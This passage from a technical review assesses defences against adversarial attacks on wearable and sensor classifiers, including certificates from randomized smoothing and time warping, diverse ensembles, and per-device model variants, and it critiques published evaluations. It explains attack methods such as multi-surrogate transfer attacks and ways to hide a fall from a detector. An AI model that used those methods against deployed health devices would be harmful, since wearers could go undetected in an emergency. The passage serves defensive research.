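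An attacker's change shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by some distance *s*. The shape of the classifier's decision boundary is unknown, but Cohen and colleagues prove that, with two labels, the worst boundary consistent with *p*_A is flat and at right angles to the shift. In that case, the winning label's share of the vote falls from *p*_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − *s*/*σ*). With *σ* = 0.25 and *p*_A = 0.9, a shift of 0.1 lowers the share to 81% and a shift of 0.2 lowers it to 68%. The label cannot change until the share reaches 50%. The proof holds for any classifier *f*, including decision trees and convolutional networks.

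No one can compute *p*_A exactly for a network, so the software estimates it. In the main experiments, it first ran 100 noisy copies of the input through the network to guess the winning label. It then ran 100,000 new noisy copies, counted the votes for that label, and calculated a lower bound on *p*_A that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time. It set *p*_B to one minus that bound.

The noise also lowers accuracy. Cohen and colleagues train *f* on noisy examples because a network trained only on clean inputs would classify noisy ones poorly. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a network smoothed with *σ* = 0.25 classified 67% of images correctly, and 49% correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5.

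### The certificate for a wearable window

For the scaled accelerometer window of 384 numbers, the formula gives a radius of 0.32 if *σ* is 0.25 and 90% of the noisy copies get the label "walking", with the rest going to one other label. Within that radius, an attacker could change a single reading by 0.32, ten readings by 0.1 each, or all 384 readings by about 0.016 each (0.32 / √384).

Estimating the vote lowers these figures. The table assumes that 90% of the votes go to the winner and that the error rate is 0.1%. The last column gives the radius for a unanimous vote.

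| Noisy copies | Lower bound on *p*_A | Certified radius | Change per reading | Radius if all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.775 | 0.19 | 0.010 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.867 | 0.28 | 0.014 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.897 | 0.32 | 0.016 | 0.95 |

The budgets that Sah and Ghasemzadeh used, from 0.1 to 0.9 per reading, are far outside this range. Moving all 384 readings by 0.1 is an *l*2 change of 1.96, six times the certified radius. To certify a change that large with 90% of the vote, the designer would need *σ* = 1.5. If 1 g scales to 0.5, that is noise of about 3 g, and few classifiers would still recognise walking with that much noise.

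A certificate of 0.016 is still useful against very small changes. Larger attacks may also fail, but the proof doesn't rule them out.

### A tested certificate for time series

*Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied smoothing to six benchmark datasets. Three of them, the Cricket datasets, contain motion recordings of 300 readings each, divided into 12 classes. The table shows results for a convolutional network on one of these three.

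| Noise *σ* | Accuracy | Average certified radius | Radius spread over 300 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.3% | 0.230 | 0.013 |
| 0.4 | 83.1% | 0.814 | 0.047 |
| 0.8 | 82.3% | 1.463 | 0.084 |
| 1.6 | 78.5% | 2.078 | 0.120 |

The noise reduced accuracy surprisingly little here. But this benchmark collection usually scales recordings to a standard deviation of 1, so the figures look larger than they are. If a walking window has a standard deviation of 0.3 g, a change of 0.12 standard deviations is 0.018 on the wearable scale, close to the value in the worked example. The radii may also be slightly too large, because the average radius on another dataset was 0.248 at *σ* = 0.1, while 1,000 unanimous votes can certify at most 0.246 at the stated error rate.

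A useless model can also have a large radius, because a certificate proves only that a prediction is stable. A detector that always reports "no fall", for example, is perfectly stable. On measurements of chlorine concentration, raising *σ* from 0.1 to 1.6 increased the network's average radius from 0.144 to 3.228 while its accuracy fell from 82% to 55%. Every other model tested at that noise level also scored about 54% or 55%, so they were probably giving the most common of the three labels almost regardless of the input.

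Dong and colleagues' own method makes the vote steadier by training one network on windows with about 10% of the readings set to zero, then averaging its outputs over five fixed patterns of zeros for each noisy copy. This gave radii similar to those of five separately trained networks in a fifth of the training time. It would also save memory on a device, which would store one network instead of five. On recurrent networks, which process readings in sequence, the zeros lowered accuracy in most cases.

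They also attacked the smoothed models directly. With *σ* = 0.4, PGD attacks of *l*2 size 1.0 succeeded on 32% of Cricket windows, down from 67% without smoothing. On the chlorine data, attacks of the same size succeeded 96% of the time despite smoothing.

### When a small delay is a large change

These certificates all use Euclidean distance, under which even a short delay is a large change, as with the shifted peak in the previous section. Suppose one accelerometer axis rises and falls by 0.15 on the scaled range, twice a second, as its wearer walks. Delaying the signal by a single sample, 20 milliseconds, does not change the activity. Over 128 samples, however, the delayed trace lies at an *l*2 distance of 0.30 from the original. If all three axes move in this way, the distance is 0.52, which exceeds the certified radius of 0.32.

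Belkhouja and Doppa proposed a certificate that uses summary statistics. Their software classifies a window many times with zero-mean noise and many times with noise that shifts each channel's mean, then calculates how large the shift can be without changing the label. On the activity dataset WISDM, about 28% of windows had a certified bound of at least 1.

The paper claims that its bound covers any altered window whose means stay within the bound, but its theorem concerns only a shift in the average of the added noise. If the wider claim held, a walking window and a standing window with equal means would have to get the same label. The certificate is better understood as covering a constant offset, such as sensor drift or a slight tilt.

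Dynamic time warping, described above, handles delays better because it aligns the two signals first. Formally, an alignment *π* pairs readings of one signal with readings of the other, starting with the two first readings and ending with the two last. It may repeat a reading but never skip one or go backwards. The distance is that of the best alignment:

$$\mathrm{DTW}(x, x') = \min_{\pi} \Big( \sum_{(i,j) \in \pi} |x_i - x'_j|^2 \Big)^{1/2}$$

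The warping distance is never larger than the *l*2 distance, because pairing readings taken at the same time is one of the permitted alignments. A warping certificate of a given radius therefore covers every change that an *l*2 certificate of the same radius covers, plus many delays and stretches. However, the warping distance treats fast and slow versions of a movement as similar, which is unhelpful if the speed determines the label.

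### The 2026 certificate for anomaly detection

*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) presents what it describes as the first certificate under dynamic time warping. The certificate applies to anomaly detectors, which give each window a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It covers both attacks that hide a real fault and attacks that cause a false alarm.

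The first stage is a form of smoothing in which the software scores 1,000 noisy copies of the window and uses the median, which a few extreme values cannot distort. If 97.7% of the scores lie on the same side of the threshold, no change to the window within an *l*2 radius *r* can alter the decision. The radius *r* is two standard deviations of the noise, minus an allowance for estimation error.

The second stage converts *r* into a warping distance. Around each reading, the software finds the highest and lowest values within four time steps either side. A reading can move anywhere between these values without adding to a standard lower estimate of the warping distance, so the gap is free movement for the attacker. Let *S* be the *l*2 size of these gaps taken together and *m* the largest one. If *r* is no larger than *S*, there is no certificate. Otherwise, according to Liu and colleagues,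 the certified warping radius is

$$e = \sqrt{m^2 + r^2 - S^2} - m$$

The proof appears to contain an error. It assumes that an attacker who has used up all the free movement puts the remaining change on one time step, but spreading it over several steps requires a smaller total change. With this corrected, the argument supports only *e* = *r* − *S*. For example, with 50 readings, each with a gap of 0.1, *S* is 0.71. If *r* is 1, the published formula gives 0.61 and the corrected one gives 0.29. The published radii are therefore probably too large, but the proportion of windows with some certificate is unaffected because both formulas require *r* to exceed *S*.

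The text mentions seven datasets, but the results cover eight, none from wearables. The table shows results for COUTA, one of the three detectors tested, with *σ* = 0.5. The F1 score combines missed anomalies and false alarms into one figure, and its best value is 1.

| Dataset | F1 before smoothing | F1 after | Mean certified radius, as published | Windows certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAP (spacecraft) | 0.794 | 0.961 | 0.037 | 51% |
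| MSL (Mars rover) | 0.911 | 0.706 | 0.057 | 56% |
| SMD (servers) | 0.675 | 0.624 | 0.083 | 78% |
| SWAN | 0.780 | 0.738 | 0.022 | 15% |
| Credit card | 0.192 | 0.003 | 0.232 | 99.9% |
| Water | 0.515 | 0.598 | 0.070 | 95% |
| UCR-1 | 0.672 | 0.949 | 0.177 | 69% |
| UCR-2 | 0.886 | 0.842 | 0.022 | 39% |

The loss of detection performance is minimal in most rows, as Liu and colleagues say, but not for the Mars rover or the credit-card data. The credit-card detector has the largest mean radius but is almost useless. The F1 scores are also "point-adjusted", which inflates them for all the detectors by crediting a detector with a whole anomalous stretch if it flags any point in it.

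With *σ* = 1, the spacecraft detector had a certified F1 of about 0.5 against an attacker hiding anomalies within a warping distance of 0.2. That figure was calculated with the published formula and would be lower with the corrected one.

Liu and colleagues also ran warping-based attacks with a budget of 1.0, well above the mean certified radii. On the server data, F1 under attack was 0.253 without a defence, 0.392 with ordinary smoothing and 0.464 with their method. This advantage was measured experimentally and is not guaranteed. It presumably comes from the median and an added noise-removal step, since calculating the radius differently does not change a detector's decisions.

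Wearable signals would be a hard case for this method. For the walking trace above, the free movement on one axis over 128 samples has an *l*2 size of about 1.4. Because this exceeds the ordinary radius of 0.32, the window would get no warping certificate. Liu and colleagues saw the same tendency on the server data, where lengthening the window from 10 readings to 200 cut the certified share from 93% to 41%. They leave classification, which is what most wearables do, to future work.

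### Model runs and batteries

All the smoothing methods must run the model repeatedly to provide their guarantees. The table shows what the load would be for the watch described earlier, which classifies 45,000 windows a day, if it treated every window the same way.

| Method | Runs per window | Runs per day | Time available per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction | 1 | 45,000 | 1.28 s |
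| Smoothed prediction without a radius | 100 | 4.5 million | 13 ms |
| Warping certificate | 1,000 | 45 million | 1.3 ms |
| Five patterns of zeros | 5,000 | 225 million | 0.26 ms |
| Full certificate of Cohen and colleagues | 100,100 | 4.5 billion | 0.013 ms |

If ordinary classification used 1% of the battery each day, running the classifier even 100 times per window would drain it in a day. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds on a graphics card to certify one small CIFAR-10 photograph. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls slow prediction and certification the main weakness of randomized smoothing.

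A manufacturer could calculate the radii for test recordings on a server and have the watch do only the smoothed prediction, which takes less computation. The watch must still take the vote, because the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to a single run of *f*. The vote is also more often too close to decide when there are fewer copies. On ImageNet, the software returned no answer for 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

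An attacker can make a change just inside the certified radius that brings the vote so close to a tie that the classifier gives no answer. A fall detector then has to treat "no answer" as either a fall, which produces false alarms, or no fall, which lets the attacker hide a real fall.

Running the vote only on suspicious windows would reduce the load, but an unprotected model would have to decide which windows are suspicious. To hide a fall, an attacker would only need to make the window look ordinary to that model. Sending windows to a phone or a cloud service moves the computation off the sensor's battery but adds a radio link that someone may intercept.

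Small models can be certified with less computation. For a two-label linear detector, one division gives an exact *l*2 certificate without added noise, as in the fall example. Exact checking methods search for any harmful change to a network's input within a given size. According to Cohen and colleagues, by 2019 these methods had worked on networks with up to about 100,000 internal values, and many wearable models may be small enough. The search can run on a server while the watch uses the unmodified model, but the proofs then cover only the recordings that the manufacturer checked, not new windows from a wearer.

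## Ensembles of different models, tested against informed attackers

An ensemble runs several models on the same window and combines their outputs by voting or by averaging their scores. With three or five members, it needs far fewer model runs than randomised smoothing. But it offers no proof of robustness, so its value depends on how often one attack fools several members at once.

### The arithmetic of a vote

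Suppose a fall detector consists of three models and reports the majority label, and an attack fools each model with probability *p*. If the models err independently, the attack fools at least two of them with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

When *p* is 0.3, this comes to 21.6%, so the vote helps. If all three models err on exactly the same windows, the figure stays at 30%. When *p* is 0.6, voting with independent errors raises the figure from 60% to 64.8%, because each model is wrong more often than right. The last two columns of the table show how far other patterns of error could move the result.

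| Chance of fooling each model | Independent errors | Identical errors | Best case for the defender | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21.6% | 30% | 0% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 64.8% | 60% | 40% | 90% |

In the worst case, each window that fools any model fools exactly two, which is all the attacker needs.

Real models' errors are probably neither fully independent nor identical, because some windows are easy to attack whatever the model. Suppose an attack fools each model 90% of the time on an easy fifth of the windows and 15% of the time on the rest, which again averages 30%. Even if the models err independently within each group, the majority is wrong on 24.3% of windows, so shared difficulty alone removes about a third of the benefit that fully independent errors would give.

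In the wearable tests between model types, untargeted attacks succeeded far more than half the time. On the UCI data, the momentum attack fooled the decision tree, the nearest-neighbour model and the support vector machine in 86% to 88% of cases. If their errors were independent, at least two of the three would be wrong on 95% of windows. Targeted attacks succeeded less often, at 21%, 31% and 59% respectively. Under the same assumption, at least two models would give the attacker's label on about 30% of windows, compared with 21% for the decision tree alone.

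A fall detector could instead raise the alarm if any of its three models reports a fall. To hide a fall, the attacker must then fool all three, which happens 2.7% of the time at *p* = 0.3 and 21.6% at *p* = 0.6 if errors are independent. This rule also causes more false alarms. The detector described at the beginning reported a fall in about 81 of every 1,000 harmless events, and three such detectors combined this way would do so in about 225 if their errors were independent.

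All of this depends on the attacker ignoring the ensemble. An attacker who knows about it can search for a change to the input that fools enough members at once, and the members' errors on that input are then far from independent.

### Training models to disagree

Several methods try to make the members' weaknesses differ. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, penalise an ensemble when its members' loss gradients point the same way. For every pair of members *a* and *b*, the software computes the cosine between the two gradients and combines the results into a gradient alignment loss:

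$$\mathrm{GAL} = \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(\nabla_x J_a, \nabla_x J_b)\big)$$

The exponential gives the most closely aligned pairs the greatest weight. Training minimises the members' average loss plus half of this penalty. Kariyappa and Qureshi also added noisy copies of the images to the training data, so that the members' gradients would differ near each image as well as at the image itself.

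They tested ensembles of five networks against transfer attacks. The attacker knew the training data and the network designs, and computed the attacks on another ensemble of five. The table gives the lowest CIFAR-10 accuracy among five attacks at each budget. Ensemble adversarial training, described earlier, uses adversarial examples made on a fixed, pretrained model.

| Ensemble | Training | No attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.09 |
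|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five networks of one design | Ordinary | 88.9% | 8.6% | 3.2% |
| | Diversity | 84.0% | 50.0% | 11.7% |
| | Ensemble adversarial | 87.9% | 65.9% | 30.5% |
| | Both | 84.7% | 71.3% | 46.3% |
| Five networks of mixed design | Ordinary | 89.7% | 10.6% | 3.1% |
| | Diversity | 88.2% | 42.4% | 7.1% |
| | Ensemble adversarial | 87.4% | 66.9% | 27.9% |
| | Both | 86.4% | 69.2% | 39.7% |

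Diversity training helped a lot at the small budget but little at the large one. Ensemble adversarial training alone did better than diversity training alone, and combining the two worked best. Mixing network designs without special training barely helped against an attacker who used the same mixture.

Kariyappa and Qureshi report no white-box attack on the ensembles. They also defer the question of whether attacks computed on diversity-trained surrogates would transfer better, although an attacker who knew the defence would try such attacks first.

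In 2019, Pang and colleagues proposed another method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which lets members agree on the correct label but rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong ones. For each image, ADP removes the correct label's probability from each member's output and scales the remaining probabilities into a vector of length 1. Training then favours vectors that span a large volume. This can't work in a detector with only two labels, because each member has one probability left and single numbers span no volume. With six activity labels, ADP can diversify at most five members.

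*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-tested ADP and 12 other published defences. ADP's original evaluation had reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01. Two results looked suspicious. At a budget of 0.02 the ensemble seemed more robust than a leading adversarially trained model, and BIM beat PGD although the two attacks differ only in their starting points. The original attacks had also taken only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel value could reach the limit only if all ten steps went in the same direction.

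Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three attempts per image. Tramèr and colleagues then switched to an attack that starts from a heavily distorted, misclassified image and follows the decision boundary back towards the original. This attack reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times reduced accuracy to 0%. The wearable transfer study also set BIM's step size to the budget divided by the number of steps, so its results may understate how effective BIM could be.

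Two other ensembles did little better. The first assigned each member a different two-way split of the classes and decoded the combined outputs into a label. Its reported accuracy was 57% at a budget of 0.031. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to below 20% by removing calculations whose rounding errors seemed to be distorting the gradient and using a more stable loss. Accuracy fell below 5% when they also targeted each wrong label in turn, from five random starting points per label, and kept any successful input found along the way. The second ensemble, EMPIR, took a vote among one full-precision network and two low-precision ones. At the same budget, 100 steps of PGD on the average of the three outputs reduced its accuracy to 1.5%.

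Two later methods are not among the 13. DVERGE (2020) alters an image until one member's internal representation of it resembles that of a different image, then trains the other members to give the altered image its original label. This trains them not to rely on the fragile features that misled the first member. TRS (2021) penalises aligned gradients and also keeps the members' losses smooth, because two models with sharply curved losses can have perpendicular gradients at one point and similar ones a short distance away.

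Tramèr and colleagues used only white-box attacks, so their results do not measure how well these ensembles resist an attacker without access to the models. The results do show that the published accuracies came from attacks that had stopped too early. If an attacker can copy a product's models from a purchased unit, the white-box accuracy is the relevant figure.

### Different data, tuning and design

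In distributed-learning experiments by Andreina and colleagues, three, five or seven nodes split the CIFAR-10 training images among them, and each tuned its own learning rate, momentum and weight decay. In some runs the nodes also drew their architecture, optimiser or learning-rate schedule at random. The system averaged the nodes' outputs. Andreina and colleagues compared it with an ordinary ensemble whose members had each trained on all the images.

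The attacks targeted several surrogate models at once and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The table shows accuracy without an attack before the slash and, after it, the average share of predictions that stayed the same under three such attacks.

| Ensemble | Three members | Seven members |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88% / 31% | 94% / 37% |
| Divided data and separate tuning | 87% / 60% | 81% / 74% |
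| The same, with varied architectures | 85% / 66% | 82% / 76% |
| The same, with varied architectures, optimisers and schedules | 85% / 66% | 82% / 73% |

Nearly all of the gain appears in the second row. In a regression over all the runs, separate tuning raised the share of unchanged predictions by 34.5 percentage points, and each extra node raised it by 2.9. Varying the architectures, optimisers and schedules had no statistically significant effect, and neither did distributing the classes unevenly among the nodes or replacing the average with a vote.

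The regression cannot separate the effect of tuning from the effect of dividing the data. In every distributed run, the nodes had separate shares of the images, while the ordinary members shared all of them and came from publicly available training code. Some of the 34.5 points may therefore come from dividing the data, since theory predicts that this makes gradients less alike when data are scarce. Two more runs would separate the effects, one using separately tuned members that all see the full dataset and the other using members with ordinary settings that each see a share.

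Andreina and colleagues call the second figure "robust accuracy", but they count every prediction the attack leaves unchanged, including wrong ones. With seven nodes and varied architectures and optimisers, accuracy was 79% without an attack, while "robust accuracy" under one of the attacks was 80%. A share of 74% therefore does not mean the ensemble labelled 74% of the attacked images correctly. The loss of accuracy without an attack is also larger than it first seems, since seven ordinary members reached 94% and seven distributed ones 79% to 82%.

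The gain did not recur on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. There the ordinary ensemble already kept about 95% of its predictions, and separate tuning added 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The evidence for a large improvement therefore comes from one dataset of photographs. A wearable manufacturer also has reason for caution because dividing recordings of 30 people among seven models would leave each with about four people.

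### Why attacking several surrogates works

An attack on one surrogate exploits some weaknesses that other models share and some that they don't. Suppose every model's gradient has length 1 and consists of a common part, which all models for the task share, and a private part, which is perpendicular to every other model's. If the common part makes up a fraction *r* of the squared length, the cosine between any two models is *r*. An attacker who averages the gradients of *K* surrogates keeps the common part in full, while the private parts largely cancel. The cosine with a target outside the group rises to

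$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r + (1-r)/K}}$$

With *r* = 0.2, one surrogate gives a cosine of 0.20, four give 0.32 and twenty give 0.41. As more are added, the cosine approaches √0.2, or about 0.45. If the target is linear and the attacker has an *l*2 budget, using four surrogates therefore does 58% more damage than using one, although the attacker has learned nothing new about the target.

Averaging helps the defender less. If the target is an average of four such models, its gradient shrinks from 1 to 0.63, and a white-box attacker needs 1.6 times the budget. But a transferred attack acts through the part of the gradient that all members share, so it lowers the average score as much as it lowers a typical member's. In this simplified model, averaging therefore adds protection only against an attacker who can see the models. Diversity training aims to shrink the shared part but can't eliminate it, because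 every member must respond to whatever distinguishes walking from sitting.

Misaligned gradients also offer limited protection against an attacker who can see them. If five models voted by majority and had perpendicular gradients of equal size and equal margins, the attacker would need to fool three. A step midway between three perpendicular directions has a cosine of 1/√3, or 0.58, with each, so a perturbation about 1.7 times as large as the one needed to fool a single model would be enough.

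Tests of SHIELD, an ensemble for photographs, measured the same effect. Its four networks come from one pretrained network, retrained on images compressed to different JPEG qualities. SHIELD compresses blocks of each incoming image at randomly chosen qualities, then takes a vote among the networks. Its developers reported that an attacker unaware of the defence reduced accuracy by 16.3 points, compared with 57.19 points without the defence.

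Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019), several of whom had helped develop SHIELD, repeated the test with better-informed attackers in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*. They replaced the JPEG step with a smooth approximation that has a usable gradient, and averaged the attack over the four compression levels and the models under attack. The attacks targeted the label to which those models assigned the lowest probability, and could change each pixel value by up to 16 out of 255.

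| Models the attacker used | Knowledge of the JPEG step | SHIELD's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 63.3% |
| One ordinary network | No | 38.1% |
| One surrogate | Yes | 30.3% |
| Two surrogates | Yes | 26.5% |
| Three surrogates | Yes | 23.1% |
| Four surrogates | Yes | 21.4% |
| One of SHIELD's own networks | Yes | 20.3% |
| All of SHIELD's networks | Yes | 1.7% |

An attacker with four surrogate models reduced accuracy almost as much as an attacker who had one of the real networks. None of the surrogate attacks produced the chosen label, so an attacker who needed a particular result would have failed. For a fall detector with only two labels, the loss of accuracy is a better measure of the risk than the failure to produce a chosen label.

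Cornelius and colleagues also trained four networks from scratch instead of retraining one. These networks' weights were less alike, with an average cosine of 0.42 instead of 0.64, and the white-box attack produced its chosen label 48.9% of the time instead of 64.3%. Different starting points therefore made it harder for the attacker to choose the error, but accuracy under that attack was still only 2.2%, hardly better than with retraining.

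An appendix reports a mistake in the original evaluation. SHIELD's code cropped each image to its centre during testing, and the attacks did not allow for this. Further experiments showed that the cropping accounted for a significant part of the published robustness. Sensor software has many similar steps, including resampling and window alignment, and an attack that ignores one can make a defence look more robust than it is.

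### Weak defences combined

A designer might combine different defences and hope that each stops attacks the others miss. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three such combinations against an attacker who knew everything about them. The first compares a network's outputs on the original image, a copy with coarsely rounded colours and a smoothed copy, and rejects the image if the outputs differ too much. The second takes a vote between a general classifier and specialist classifiers that each cover some of the classes. The third rejects an image if any of three separately published detectors flags it as adversarial.

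The attacks on complete defences succeeded on every digit, so the table compares the average *l*2 size of the changes they needed.

| Combination | Images | No defence | Rounding alone | Combined defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding and smoothing | Digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Rounding and smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| General classifier and specialists | Digits | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
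| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

He et al. conclude that combining weak defences does not make a strong one. On CIFAR-10, the attacker needed a smaller change to beat rounding and smoothing together than to beat rounding alone. An extra check should not make an attack easier, so the earlier attack on rounding alone had presumably missed smaller changes that would have worked.

The combinations did increase the distortion an attacker needed, by 60% to 240% over no defence. He et al. consider even the largest of these distortions very small. That is debatable for the digit images, where a distortion of 4.76 spread evenly over 784 pixels changes each pixel by 17% of its range. If a sensor system could physically limit how far an attacker can move its readings, a threefold increase in the distortion needed might be worth having.

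Examples made to fool one of the three detectors often fooled the others too. Those made against the second detector fooled the first 51% of the time and the third 92% of the time, but those made against the third fooled the other two only about 20% of the time. The best single detector therefore provided most of the combined protection.

*ATHENA* (2020) argues the opposite, that two or three weak defences are too few. It trains many classifiers, each on a differently transformed copy of the data, and combines their predictions, assuming that no attack defeats every transformation. Under majority voting, adding classifiers helps if an attack fools each one less than half the time and their errors are not too dependent. An adaptive attacker would try to break both conditions by averaging the attack over the transformations, as Cornelius and colleagues did over compression levels.

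### Choosing one resistant model for motion data

In *ReLATE+*, Kocal, Gungor and colleagues (2025) also start from a collection of different models but use only one at a time. They trained 14 types of neural network on six public datasets, five of human activity and one of other motion recordings, and recorded how each performed under seven attacks. When a new dataset arrives, the software checks its frequency content for signs of tampering and estimates which of two families of attack is responsible. It then finds the most similar dataset in its records, trains that dataset's three most resistant models on the new data, and keeps the best.

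The evaluation treated each dataset in turn as the new one. On clean data, the models ReLATE+ selected averaged 93.45% accuracy, compared with 95.00% for the best possible choice and 81.00% for a random one. The attack success rate was 1.9 percentage points higher than with the best possible choice and 16.3 points lower than with a random one. ReLATE+ needed about three-quarters less computation than training and attacking all 14 models.

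Even models close to the best of the 14 can be insecure. On UWave, a set of hand gestures recorded with an accelerometer, attacks on the chosen models still succeeded 42.9% of the time. A random choice was only 1.5 points better than the worst model on average, which suggests that most of the models were easy to fool and would have made poor voters.

Selecting the model with the lowest attack success rate also risks choosing one that is not robust. As the ADP case illustrates, the rate can be low because the model's gradient misleads the attack. The software needs longer attacks, or attacks that do not use the gradient, to distinguish such a model from a robust one.

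Kocal and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about ReLATE+. Such an attacker could keep changes small, since reducing the maximum change from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the wavelet detector's success against FGSM from 92.7% to 44.0%. The attacker could also imitate the frequencies of normal movement, or use the public datasets to predict which model ReLATE+ will choose. Even without an attack, the detector classified one dataset as fully attacked.

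### What a credible test needs

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one the tester builds after the defence is completely specified, using full knowledge of how it works. If the designer changes the defence in response, the tester has to start again. Nearly all the defences Tramèr and colleagues broke had already faced some adaptive attack, often one borrowed from work on a different defence. They argue that no automatic procedure can replace an attack designed for each defence.

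The tester should first attack the complete ensemble system, including filtering, scaling and the rule that combines the answers. A simple objective, such as the average of the members' scores, is a good start. The tester should then add steps until more make no difference, repeat the attack from several random starting points, and try at least one attack of a different kind. BIM, PGD and the momentum method are too similar to serve as that different attack, because if one fails, the others probably will too.

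Whatever the defence, accuracy above zero indicates a faulty attack when the attacker's budget is large enough to replace the signal altogether. One of the 13 defences, which detects tampered speech recordings, had survived some attacks with no limit on their size. Tramèr and colleagues took this as proof of an error in the evaluation, since such an attacker could drown out the original recording.

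Athalye, Carlini and Wagner advise reporting the best attack for each input instead of a separate average for each attack. If three attacks each fool 30% of windows, each average would show 70% accuracy, but an attacker who knows which attack works on which window may fool up to 90%. A white-box attacker can find this out by testing on a copy of the system. Someone with a single attempt at a stranger's watch can't, and their average success rate is no higher than that of the best single attack, which is 30% here.

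Testers should also check any claim about transfer using surrogates that imitate the defence. If the product is a diversity-trained ensemble, the tester should train several ensembles by the same method on other people's recordings, attack them together, and add more until the attack success score stops rising. The tester should report the results alongside those of the best single member and of one model trained on all the data, with missed events and false alarms listed separately. Without that comparison, a designer cannot know whether the extra members are worth the memory and battery life they use.

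None of the sensor ensembles described so far has passed such a test. ReLATE+ was tested against attacks on its individual models but not on its detector or selection procedure, and the four-model activity ensemble with matched augmentation was tested against noise but not attacks. A stacking ensemble for predictive maintenance, which Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli designed in 2022 to withstand white-box attacks, would be a good candidate for an independent re-test. The self-ensemble by Dong and colleagues has come closest, because they attacked the smoothed system directly and could also certify its robustness. However, its members are all the same network, and on motion data it was certified only against small input changes.

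## Giving each device a different model

Cross-device attacks work because manufacturers usually train one model and copy it into every unit they sell. An ensemble doesn't change this if every unit runs the same ensemble. As *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) points out, an attack found on one copy always works on an identical copy. The attacker can also take their time, because the model stays the same until the next software update.

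If each device carried a different model, an attack developed on one would work on others only to the extent that it transferred between models. Engineers can vary the models by retraining them on the device, training a new version after each leak, or altering the weights of one model before delivery. Researchers have tested these methods on images of digits, objects, road signs, faces and skin lesions, so the results below are not direct evidence about accelerometers or heart monitors.

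### Retraining on the device

In *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Yan and Tan (2019) describe a defence for driver-assistance cameras in which the models keep changing after the car is sold. They assume the attacker has the factory model and its training data and knows how the defence works. Only the random numbers each car generates are secret.

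The car's computer copies the factory model and shifts every weight by a random amount. In a layer whose weights run from −0.5 to 0.5, the default setting moves each weight by up to 0.1. The computer then retrains the copy until its accuracy on a validation set stops improving. It makes 20 variants this way, which vote on each image, and it treats disagreement among them as a sign of attack. When idle, it can train new variants to replace the oldest.

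Song and colleagues first tested a single new model, with the same design as the factory model, against attacks that had all fooled the factory model. The attacks still fooled the new model in 6.72% of cases on handwritten digits, 7.17% on road signs and 17.3% on CIFAR-10.

A determined attacker would probably succeed more often than in Song and colleagues' tests, which used the Carlini-Wagner attack in its weakest setting. That attack often transferred badly in the wearable tests too. When Song and colleagues allowed larger changes to the CIFAR-10 images, more of the attacks transferred.

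At the best settings, the system labelled 98% of attacked images correctly on both CIFAR-10 and road signs when 20 variants voted. Retrained variants did worse on digits, where models trained from scratch came close to 100%. Training from scratch took up to four times as many passes through the data as retraining.

These tests used only attacks generated from the factory model. An attacker who knows the method could make 20 variants and attack them all together. Attacking several surrogates together worked well against SHIELD, so this is the obvious next test. Song and colleagues' threat model allows such an attacker, but their experiments do not include one.

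The defence did not reduce accuracy on ordinary images, and on CIFAR-10 the vote improved it slightly. False alarms are a bigger problem. In its strictest setting, the system flagged more than 20% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images as attacks. On road signs, a looser setting flagged 4%, and having a human check the flagged images raised the success rate against attacks to nearly 100%, though Song and colleagues assume that this human never errs. On the watch that classifies 45,000 windows a day, 4% would mean 1,800 queries a day, and few wearers could label an accelerometer trace, so a wearable would have to rely on the vote alone.

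Running all 20 variants on every input takes time, so Song and colleagues also ran them one after another, starting with three chosen at random and stopping once enough agreed. The software used 3.08 to 8.37 variants on average, depending on how much agreement it required. This took about 20% to 50% as long as running all 20 in parallel. On road signs, with false alarms at 4%, stopping early lowered the success rate against attacks by 2.2%. At those averages, the watch would need about 140,000 to 380,000 model runs a day, compared with 4.5 million for smoothed prediction.

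Retraining 20 variants of a road-sign model took about 45 minutes on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer with a graphics processor. Song and colleagues did not measure the energy used, but they set the board to its 30-watt mode, so the total was at most about 22.5 watt-hours. A 300 mAh watch battery stores roughly 1.1 watt-hours, so the job could take up to about 20 full charges. A model for accelerometer windows would need less computation than one for images, and a watch could retrain while charging, but its processor is much less powerful than the Jetson's.

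Each unit must also store the training data. A manufacturer that followed the guideline to train on private recordings would therefore have to put those recordings in every product it sells.

### New versions after a leak

Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, keep one model in service at a time and replace it when someone steals it. The replacement has to resist attacks built on every version stolen so far, and the owner has to make it different without new training data.

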